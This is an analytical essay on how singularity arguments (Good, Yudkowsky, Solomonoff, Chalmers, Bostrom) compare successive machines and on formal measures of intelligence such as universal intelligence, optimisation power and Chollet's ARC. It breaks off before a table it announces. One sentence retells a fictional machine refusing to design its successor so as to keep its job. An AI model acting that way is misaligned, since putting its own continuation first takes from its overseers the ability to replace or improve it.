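# What "improvement" means in singularity arguments, and how successive machines can be compared

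## The argument that better machines will build still better machines

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become more intelligent than people and then rapidly reach much higher levels of intelligence by designing their own successors. The process in which AI systems produce better AI systems, which then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. A rapid rise far beyond human intelligence by this route is called an intelligence explosion. Some writers use "singularity" more loosely for any technical change too fast to foresee, but Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes the intelligence explosion to be the core of the idea.

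The argument depends heavily on what "better" means. It requires comparing a machine with its human makers, and then each machine with the next, so its conclusion can only be as clear as those comparisons.

### Good's argument

The standard form of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest took Good a single sentence. Laid out in steps, with a link at the third step that Chalmers supplies, it runs:

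1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine surpasses every human at designing machines.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than any that people can design. Since people designed it, that new machine is better than itself.
4. The new machine stands in the same position towards a further one, and so on down the line.
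5. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence is "left far behind".

These steps use different kinds of comparison. "Far surpass" compares a machine with the cleverest human across all intellectual activities and indicates a large margin. "Even better machines", Good's phrase for what the first machine could design, compares one machine with another, but Good names neither an activity nor a margin. "Left far behind" again compares machines with humans and indicates a large margin.

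The reasoning has a gap between the fourth step and the fifth. Humans are far behind from the start by definition, but "explosion" also implies that the distance keeps growing fast. That does not follow from each machine being better than the last. Suppose the second machine is one unit ahead of the first, the third half a unit ahead of the second, the fourth a quarter of a unit ahead of the third, and so on. The improvement never stops, but no machine ever gets two units ahead of the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but the premises as stated do not guarantee one.

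Good made one guess about how steeply a machine's ability rises with cost just above the human level, but gave no measurement to support it. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good granted that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one.

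### Smarter, faster or more numerous

Good's argument is about intelligence. Two neighbouring arguments reach a similar runaway without any machine becoming more intelligent than the first.

One is the speed explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, described it briefly in the essay *Staring into the Singularity*, announced on a mailing list in November 1996 (Yudkowsky, 1996) and quoted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012). The argument assumes that computing speed doubles every two years and that machines of human ability then take over the research, running on the computers they improve. Each doubling still takes them two years of work, but once their speed has doubled, they do that work in one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The waiting times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so in theory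 speed passes every finite level within four years of the first human-level machine.

The other is what Chalmers calls the population explosion, a rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers. The mathematics is older than Yudkowsky's essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined one machine with roughly a human's problem-solving ability, then about ten thousand copies of it, enough to match the world's computer scientists, and then a capacity many times that. Let *c* be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on machines. Then

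d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money buys machines. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set *A* at (ln 2)/4, so that the cost halves every four years with human researchers alone. Once there are as many machines as humans in the community, *c* is 2 and the cost halves every two years. For any positive spending, *c* reaches infinity at a finite date. This takes about four and a half years if a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community, and about eleven years with a tenth of that budget. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and expected something more like hundredfold growth over the eleven years.

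Both arguments assume that research time shrinks in step with the speed or number of the researchers. Yudkowsky now considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". In the later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much more slowly Intel's engineers would design the next chips with only 1998 computers, and doubted that progress would fall to anything near its 1998 rate. If he is right, computer speed is only one of the things that determine the pace of progress. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes a related point about algorithms in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If nine-tenths of the component processes can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole can run at most ten times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to a design cycle that includes building a factory.

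Whether either kind of growth counts as an increase in intelligence is partly a matter of definition. Chalmers stipulates that speed with no other change does not count. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay also treated "smartness" as separate from speed, and in a passage Yudkowsky quoted on the mailing list, defined it by what a mind finds obvious, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. Hutter, a computer scientist, shows why speed and intelligence are hard to separate. The inhabitants of a simulated world would notice nothing if the whole world were sped up with them. But if only one inhabitant were sped up, it would have longer to think before each event, so its decisions should improve and it would look cleverer to everyone else.

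It is also unclear whether adding more minds increases intelligence. Hutter observes that if extra computing power only adds minds of the same kind, each stays as limited as before. The society may still invent faster, and an ant colony does seem more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter finds no clear correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome. In an afterthought, Solomonoff expected a single machine with *n* times the processing capacity to do much more than *n* times the science, because its parts would share everything, whereas human colleagues have to talk to each other.

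A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion can also happen together. Chalmers imagines that each machine takes at most two years of its own subjective time to produce another that is twice as fast and ten per cent more intelligent. An infinite number of generations would then fit into four calendar years.

### Two meanings of "generation"

In a singularity argument, a generation is one machine in a chain where each machine designs the next, or is at least replaced by it. Good had the stronger relation in mind, in which ultraintelligent machines would design every ultraintelligent machine after the first. The computer industry has long used the word more loosely. Solomonoff mentions Japan's "5th generation computer" project of the 1980s, which aimed to put many expert systems (programs that hold the knowledge of a particular field) into one very large, very fast computer, but no fourth-generation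 computer designed it. A company's numbered products also form this looser kind of series, since version five replaces version four on the market but the same engineers may have built both.

The difference matters because Good's inference assumes that the quality of each machine follows from the design skill of the one before. When a new release beats an old one, the gain may have come from a bigger budget, cheaper chips or a researcher's good idea. The series then shows progress without supporting the step from "better machine" to "better designer". Many real cases will fall in between, with engineers using the present model to do part of the work on its successor. How much of the gain to credit to the model is then a question of fact, which we can't answer from the release numbers.

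Good also recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". The comparison is then between earlier and later states of the same machine.

### Better at what, by how much, and by whose test

The claim that one machine has designed a better one is incomplete until we know what the new machine is better at. Good's definition avoids this problem for the first machine in the chain, which surpasses humans at everything, but not for existing machines. Good knew this, and wrote that when people and computers worked together at chess, the machine had the advantage in speed and accuracy and the human in imagination. A successor might likewise improve in one ability but not in another. The chain continues only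 if skill at designing machines grows, and that skill may or may not improve along with the rest.

How much better each machine is than the last can vary enormously depending on what is measured. Thorstad notes that the best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become some 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. Chess ratings show much more modest growth. Skill at the game is usually measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, points out that computer chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while the underlying computing power grew exponentially.

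Comparing machines also requires choosing a test. Good worried that a program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, "a hollow victory", and suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game to make memorised openings useless. The result can also depend on the judge. Good remarked that much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master, so many observers may see imagination in a machine that is only following a routine. If the chain of machines went far enough, humans might no longer be able to judge them, and only other machines would be competent to do so. Hutter expects that people watching from outside would follow the machines' affairs for a while, perhaps in slow motion, but would eventually fail to recognise any further rise in intelligence.

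### Scales and rankings

Asking "how much" makes sense only on some kinds of scale. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they record. Temperature can illustrate the three kinds that matter here.

Ranking five days from coldest to warmest by feel and numbering them 1 to 5 gives an ordinal scale. The numbers show only the order, so 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 would have done as well. A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But its zero is a convention, so multiples have no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two readings are 140 and 86, and the first is no longer double the second.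 The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero and is a ratio scale, so multiples are meaningful. The two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvin, so the hotter one is hotter by about a tenth.

Good's phrases require different kinds of scale. "Even better machines" requires only an ordinal scale, but "far surpass" and "left far behind" compare the sizes of gaps, which requires at least an interval scale. Chalmers's figure of ten per cent requires a true zero of intelligence, as do the "orders of magnitude" that many singularity writers speak of. Stevens thought that psychologists usefully assess human intelligence on ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales", and saw no need to say what zero intelligence would be. Such scales may be enough for comparing people, but they can't support a claim that a machine is ten per cent, or a thousand times, more intelligent.

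It may not even be possible to put all machines in order. In a full ranking, any two systems can be compared, and either one is ahead or they tie. Any measure that gives each system a single number (a scalar measure) produces a full ranking. In a partial ranking, some pairs cannot be compared. Partial rankings usually come from dominance, where one system ranks above another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. If each of two systems is better at something, neither ranks above the other, and they are not tied. This matters for the third step of Good's argument, which refers to a machine better than any that people can design. If the ranking is partial, the best machines people can design may include several that cannot be ranked against each other, and a new machine could surpass one of these without surpassing the rest.

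Take three invented machines. A designed B, and B designed C. The scores are tasks solved out of 100.

| Machine | Chip design | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 80 |

B is better than A on any reading of "better". C is better than B at programming but worse at chip design, so whether it is better overall depends on how the two abilities are weighted. A plain average puts C ahead, 65 to 57.5, but if chip design counts four times as much as programming, B leads, 59 to 56. If building the next machine depends mostly on new chips, C is a step backwards, though many people shown the table would call it an advance. Requiring only that each machine be better than the last at something doesn't solve the problem, because later machines could alternate forever between B's scores and C's, each beating the one before it at either chip design or programming.

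## What it means to call one machine more intelligent than another

Whether machine B or machine C was better overall depended on how much weight to give chip design and programming. A general definition of intelligence would set these weights in advance for every machine and task.

Psychologists designed IQ tests for people, so the tests may not be a good way to compare the intelligence of machines. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that an IQ test relies on the assumption that the person taking it is not simply a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. This assumption is safe for humans, because people who score well on one kind of test tend to score well on others (psychologists call what the scores share a general factor). But a computer could be such a collection, and could have a respectable IQ while being almost useless for other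 tasks.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start with the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. A game of chess with a reward for winning is one example of an environment. The rewards in any environment add up to at most 1, so agent *π*'s expected total reward in environment *μ*, written *V*(*π*, *μ*), lies between 0 and 1.

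There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*μ*), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

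summed over all computable environments.

A toy example has only two environments, a guessing game whose shortest program is 2 bits long and a maze whose shortest program is 4 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The guessing game then has a weight of 1/4 and the maze 1/16. Machine P expects a reward of 0.4 in the guessing game and 0.9 in the maze, while machine Q expects 0.6 and 0.3.

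- P scores 0.4/4 + 0.9/16 = 0.156.
- Q scores 0.6/4 + 0.3/16 = 0.169.

Q is the more intelligent machine on this measure, though P is three times as good at the maze.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter want a measure that, on average, rewards agents for using Occam's razor, as such tests do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

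On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations, because Deep Blue can play one fairly complex game and nothing else. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer could run it. Nobody knows where humans would rank. Legg and Hutter say people might not do especially well compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

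Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested testing a machine on a large sample of randomly generated environments and weighting each result by the length of the program behind it. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value but nobody can be sure how close they are.

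Even an exact score would mostly reflect performance on very simple tasks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that performance in environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determines the score. Yet almost all environments are more complex than that, because there are only finitely many programs of 100 bits or fewer. A machine could become much better at some very complex task, such as designing its successor, while its universal intelligence hardly changed.

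### How the reference machine can change the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the formal theory, choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another reference machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, the size of a translator between the two.

Changing the description lengths by a couple of bits can change which machine scores higher, even if the machines stay the same. In a language with a short built-in command for mazes, the maze might take 2 bits and the guessing game 4. This swaps the two weights and puts P well ahead, with a score of 0.4/16 + 0.9/4 = 0.25 against Q's 0.6/16 + 0.3/4 = 0.11.

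Legg and Hutter knew that the order could change, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be without that restriction. They take AIXI, which has the top score on its own reference machine, and describe an environment in which AIXI's first action brings a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action brings the maximum reward for ever. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and all other environments a combined weight of 0.001. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

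Cutting the other environments' weights to a thousandth is a modest change by the standards of the theory, since it has about the same effect as making each of their programs ten bits longer. Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum under some choice of reference machine.

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the ones behind their main results unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory test for a natural one. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank reference machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

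Pure prediction does not have this problem. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, changing the reference machine changes the number of errors an ideal predictor makes only by a constant. A predictor gets feedback on every prediction, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If an agent's starting assumptions lead it to avoid an action, it may never get the evidence needed to correct them.

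### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The weights would not matter if one machine did at least as well as the other in every environment. If Q had scored 0.95 in the maze, it would have beaten P on any reference machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, there is an environment that responds to both in the same way until their actions first differ, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing.

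The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997, show that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight. Prediction works in a similar way. Suppose a program has seen the bits 1, 1, 1 and has to predict the next. If all sixteen four-bit sequences are equally likely, 1110 is as likely as 1111, so predicting another 1 is no better than predicting a 0 or tossing a coin. Seeing more bits beforehand would not help.

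Some critics have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that those theorems give every task equal weight, while their own measure does not. This answers the objection as stated. In a world with regularities, a machine that finds and uses them can do better over a very wide range of tasks than one that does not.

The theorems imply that a general measure can rank machines only by treating some problems as more important or more likely than others. "Better at everything" can't mean better at every possible problem. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine avoids this difficulty because it covers only the intellectual activities of humans, which involve a tiny and highly structured selection of possible problems.

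### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure starts from what a machine achieves and asks how unlikely it would be to get an equally good result by chance. The procedure in the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* has four steps:

1. Rank all possible outcomes according to the machine's preferences.
2. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
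4. Turn the fraction upside down and take the logarithm to base 2. The answer is in bits.

Take a circuit with ten on-off switches, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. A machine wants the circuit to run as fast as possible and finds the single fastest setting. One outcome in 1,024 meets that target, so the machine has exerted log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimisation power. Finding the fourth-fastest setting would have earned 8 bits, since four outcomes in 1,024 are at least that good. A target that one outcome in a million meets is worth about 20 bits. (Bostrom uses the phrase "optimization power" differently, in a model of growth where it means the effort that goes into improving a system.)

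The figure depends on the machine's preferences. If it was trying to save electricity, and half of all settings use no more than the one it chose, the same choice scores only one bit. An observer who doesn't know the preferences has to infer them from behaviour, and the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that almost any behaviour is a success by some set of preferences. For example, a lottery could be described as preferring whatever numbers it draws. Yudkowsky's answer is to attribute preferences only when doing so helps predict what will happen next.

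The figure also depends on how we count the outcomes. If the 1,024 settings produce only 16 different speeds, we could count speeds instead of settings. The fastest is then one outcome in 16, and the machine gets 4 bits for the same work. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, replaces the count with a default probability distribution, such as our beliefs about what would happen if the machine did nothing. If the circuit had an even chance of reaching its fastest setting without the machine, the machine's contribution would be 1 bit.

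Even with the preferences and the count agreed, the number of bits can be a poor guide to difficulty. A reader named Toby gave an example in the comments on a follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One program has to output ten million identical bits. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Another has to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Far more sequences qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, but the song is much harder to produce than the identical bits, which take only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that identical bits would be the harder target for a machine making blind guesses. People find the task easy because they see the short solution at once. His reply is a fair defence of the measure as a description of results, but it implies that bits alone don't tell us how clever the machine was.

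Time and resources are missing as well. A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Optimization* observed that if they don't count, the best method is usually to try every possibility. Yudkowsky had proposed to deal with this by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. Hanson objected that simply dividing makes little sense, and suggested studying how output on each task varies with different inputs, as economists do for a factory.

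Yudkowsky largely agreed. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per calculation, but the second is probably much better designed, because it hit a target 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times smaller with only twice the work. He accepted that a partial ranking might be the most we can get, with one mind above another if it does better with the same resources.

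### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, also made efficiency the core of a definition, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), but chose different things to divide by. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With several terms left out, the formula for one task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

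and the overall score is a weighted average across a chosen range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has met in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had from the start, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning.

Two programs can learn to play a new game equally well and still differ in intelligence on this measure, which divides the game's generalisation difficulty by the sum of a program's useful starting knowledge and the experience it needs. In invented units, if the difficulty is 6 and each program starts with 1 unit of knowledge, a program that needs 2 units of experience scores 6 ÷ 3 = 2, while one that needs 11 units scores 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. The first is four times as intelligent on this measure. A chess program whose makers supplied all its knowledge of chess would score poorly however well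 it played.

The full formula relies on the same uncomputable program length as universal intelligence, so it too gives no exact scores in practice. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks. Chollet chose tasks that suit humans and built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), from puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object.

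AI systems now do well on the first two versions. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on the first version within the organisers' computing limit, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing power. The second, harder version was released in March 2025, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 per cent on it. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The leading models at its launch scored under 1 per cent, but stronger models have since replaced them.

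These scores measure Chollet's quantity only indirectly. In the first two versions, the score is the share of puzzles solved. A model can raise it by practising on thousands of similar puzzles, which the formula would count as experience. The third version comes closer because it compares the number of actions a system needs with the number a human needs.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Some theorists prefer to describe several ways of surpassing humans and leave the single score aside. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), names three:

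- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** is a large group of lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind.

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) suit different work. A large group does well on problems that split into independent parts, while a fast mind does better when each step depends on the one before. Bostrom argues that in the long run each form could achieve the same things, since any of them could develop the technology to create the other two.

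Bostrom's scheme helps describe a machine, but it doesn't let us rank two machines of different forms or say how far ahead one is. Quality superintelligence is also hard to define precisely, because its definition relies on "smarter", the word we wanted to explain. Bostrom illustrates it with the gap between humans and other animals. Hutter similarly notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, even if we can't say exactly why they are more intelligent.

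Hutter nevertheless doubts that anyone can cleanly separate speed from intelligence. Speeding up a single inhabitant of a simulated world should improve its decisions, but speeding up its surroundings instead can help too. Someone with very slow colleagues would get more done if the colleagues worked faster, and would have more information for each decision. Relative to the colleagues, though, that person has become slower, so whether there has been a gain can depend on whose time we measure by.

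Many programs also give better answers when they have more time. If a chess program looks further ahead the longer it runs, a faster processor will make it choose better moves under the same time limit, even though the program hasn't changed. Hutter asks whether a new program is more intelligent than an old one if it gives exactly the same answers, only sooner. If a faster chip adds no intelligence, it is hard to see why faster software with identical output should.

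In a simple enough world, speed may be the only thing left to improve. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and two machines that follow it can differ only in how quickly they move.

Chalmers, replying to Hutter and other commentators, agrees that the boundary between gains in speed and gains in intelligence is not easy to draw. He proposes separating improvements in speed from improvements in the algorithm, which he thinks we can do reasonably well, and then stipulating which of them count as increases in intelligence. On this approach, a chess program moved to a faster processor has gained only speed.

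The stipulation makes arguments clearer, but speed remains just as important, because a machine can become far more powerful without becoming more intelligent in the stipulated sense. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being might be as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its algorithm were no better than ours.

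### A faster machine, a second copy and more memory

Even simple upgrades count as improvements under some definitions but not others. The table shows which upgrades count under each definition if the machine's design otherwise stays the same.

| Definition | Made faster | Copied | Given more memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No, if its choices stay the same | No, unless the copies act as one better agent | Yes, if it makes better choices |
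| Optimisation power, in bits | Yes, if it finds better results in the time allowed | Yes, for their combined results | Yes, if it finds better results |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | No, if it needs as much experience as before | No, if each copy learns alone | Yes, if it learns from less experience |
| Bostrom's three forms | Towards speed superintelligence | Towards collective superintelligence | Towards quality superintelligence, if it thinks better |

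How fast a machine computes makes no difference to its universal intelligence, because agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. A machine still scores higher if it learns from fewer turns. A chess program that must move within a time limit is an awkward case, because a faster processor can change its moves and therefore its score.

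Optimisation power can rise with speed alone. A machine that tries settings at random and keeps the best will, after 1,024 tries, typically have a result that only about one setting in 1,024 can match, which counts as 10 bits. At twice the speed, it makes 2,048 tries in the same time and gets about 11 bits. But it scores lower on Yudkowsky's efficiency measure, because its bits per try have fallen by almost half. If the machine repeated the same task, a score in bits per second would be proportional to processor speed. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's essay, objected that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

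Copying a machine has a similar effect. If two copies each solve a separate ten-switch problem, the chance of matching both results at random is one in 1,024 × 1,024, so together they have exerted 20 bits. They have also used twice the resources, so the bits per unit of resources are unchanged. For Bostrom, two copies would be a very small step towards a collective superintelligence, which needs a large number of minds and results far better than any existing system's.

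Memory helps only if the machine can use it. Legg and Hutter describe a game that rewards the player for doing the opposite of what it did last time. Their basic table-keeping program cannot learn this, because it does not connect its present action with its previous one. A version that keeps a longer history can, and will in general have higher universal intelligence. If the makers instead fill the extra memory with ready-made answers, universal intelligence and optimisation power go up if the answers lead to better results, whatever their source. But Chollet's definition treats the stored answers as priors, so the machine may count as less intelligent than before.

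## Chalmers's argument and the capacities it needs

The definitions of intelligence above differ on which upgrades make a machine more intelligent. Chalmers gave two forms of the singularity argument, one that assumes a general measure of intelligence and one that instead uses a narrower capacity, such as programming ability. Both rely on the same claim about how skill at designing machines grows from each machine to the next.

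### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers uses three labels. AI means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
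3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that there are no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. The term doesn't cover everything that could prevent a singularity, because the argument would then show little more than that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

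Chalmers argues that human-level AI is possible because we could in principle simulate a brain on a computer, and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The step to AI+ depends on the method that produced the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if we can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because having better sex would not make the children more intelligent. A learning algorithm is probably extendible.

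The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on Good's reasoning, and it requires comparing the intelligence of each system with that of the one before it. Chalmers admits that the argument takes for granted that intelligence is a real property and that we can say which of two systems has more of it. Without this, the labels AI+ and AI++ would be meaningless. For this form of the argument, he supposes that some measure gives every system a number based entirely on its behaviour.

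The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in what it measures would still be enormously important. This is a good answer about importance, but a measure centred on human abilities might still miss whatever makes a machine good at designing machines, which is the skill the argument depends on.

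### The induction

Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, which may be a group of people. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. A machine counts as AI₂ only if AI₁ created it and it is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁. The same rule applies to AI₃ and every later machine.

The argument then uses mathematical induction, which proves a claim for a first case and shows that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. Suppose that a machine at least δ more intelligent than its creator can always create something at least δ more intelligent than anything its creator could create. AI₀ could create AI₁, so AI₁ can create a machine at least δ more intelligent than itself, which is AI₂. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can create AI₃, and so on.

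If the human creators score 100 on some scale and AI₁ scores 110, then δ is 10. AI₂ scores at least 120 and AI₃ at least 130. If superintelligence starts at 1,000, the chain reaches it by AI₉₀ at the latest. This closes the gap in Good's argument, because the steps can no longer shrink toward zero.

The argument depends on the supposition about what each machine can create. Chalmers calls this a proportionality thesis, and states it as the claim that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". It only has to hold for one type of machine, for one value of δ, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

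A critic might doubt that steps of size δ would ever add up to a gap as large as the one between a human and a mouse. To meet this objection, Chalmers makes δ a ratio and defines superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Each machine must then be more intelligent than the last by, say, 10 per cent instead of 10 points.

### The version without intelligence

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single property. Others accept that it is one in humans but doubt that it is in machines, whose abilities may not be correlated as ours are. Chalmers therefore restates the argument with two capacities, G and H, in place of intelligence. G is a capacity that lets each machine build a successor with more of it, and his example is programming ability. H is a capacity we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning.

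Chalmers also needs a measure of the power to create systems with G, which he writes as G′. G′(x) is the highest level of G in any system that x could create. If G is programming ability, G(x) is how well x programs, and G′(x) is how well the best programmer that x could build would program.

Two definitions connect these measures, all of which take positive numbers as values:

- G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with 10 per cent more G than another has at least 10 per cent more H.
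- G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. Enough G guarantees as much H as we like, though it may take a great deal of G to get a little more H.

G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. We can create a system with more G than we have, so G′(us) > G(us). And G strictly tracks G′ along any chain of systems that starts with us and has more G at each step. The proof is short:

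1. Let AI₀ be us. We can create AI₁ with more G than we have. Let δ now be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
2. Since G strictly tracks G′, G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
3. We were able to create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). Therefore G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁), and AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G.
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every later machine, so G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀).
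5. Since δ is greater than 1, G eventually passes any level, unless a defeater intervenes. If G loosely tracks H, then H does too.

Suppose, for example, that people program at level 100 and the best programmer they can build is at level 110. That machine has 1.1 times its makers' G, so its G′ must be at least 1.1 times theirs, or 1.1 × 110 = 121. It can build a machine at level 121, which can build one at level 133.1, and so on.

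Chalmers also shows that weaker premises would be enough. The argument still works if G tracks the capacity to create systems with H, rather than H itself. Better designers might be better at creating happy systems, for example, even if they are no happier themselves. The chain could also start with a system generally far below the human level if that system were able to improve itself, though Chalmers thinks humans are the clearest case of a system with that power.

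### Steady and shrinking gains

If G grows by 10 per cent each generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, because 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If reaching the level of H we care about requires a thousandfold increase in G, the chain needs 73 generations.

The induction doesn't establish how long this would take. Chalmers expects the steps to be quick because AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. At two years a generation, 49 generations would take 98 years, which is longer than "within decades" usually means. At six months, they would take under 25 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects each way of improving AI to have a minimum time. He puts this at months for designing better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), and at decades for designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making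 method.

The result is very different if the gains shrink. Chalmers raises the possibility that a 10 per cent increase leads to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table starts both cases at 100.

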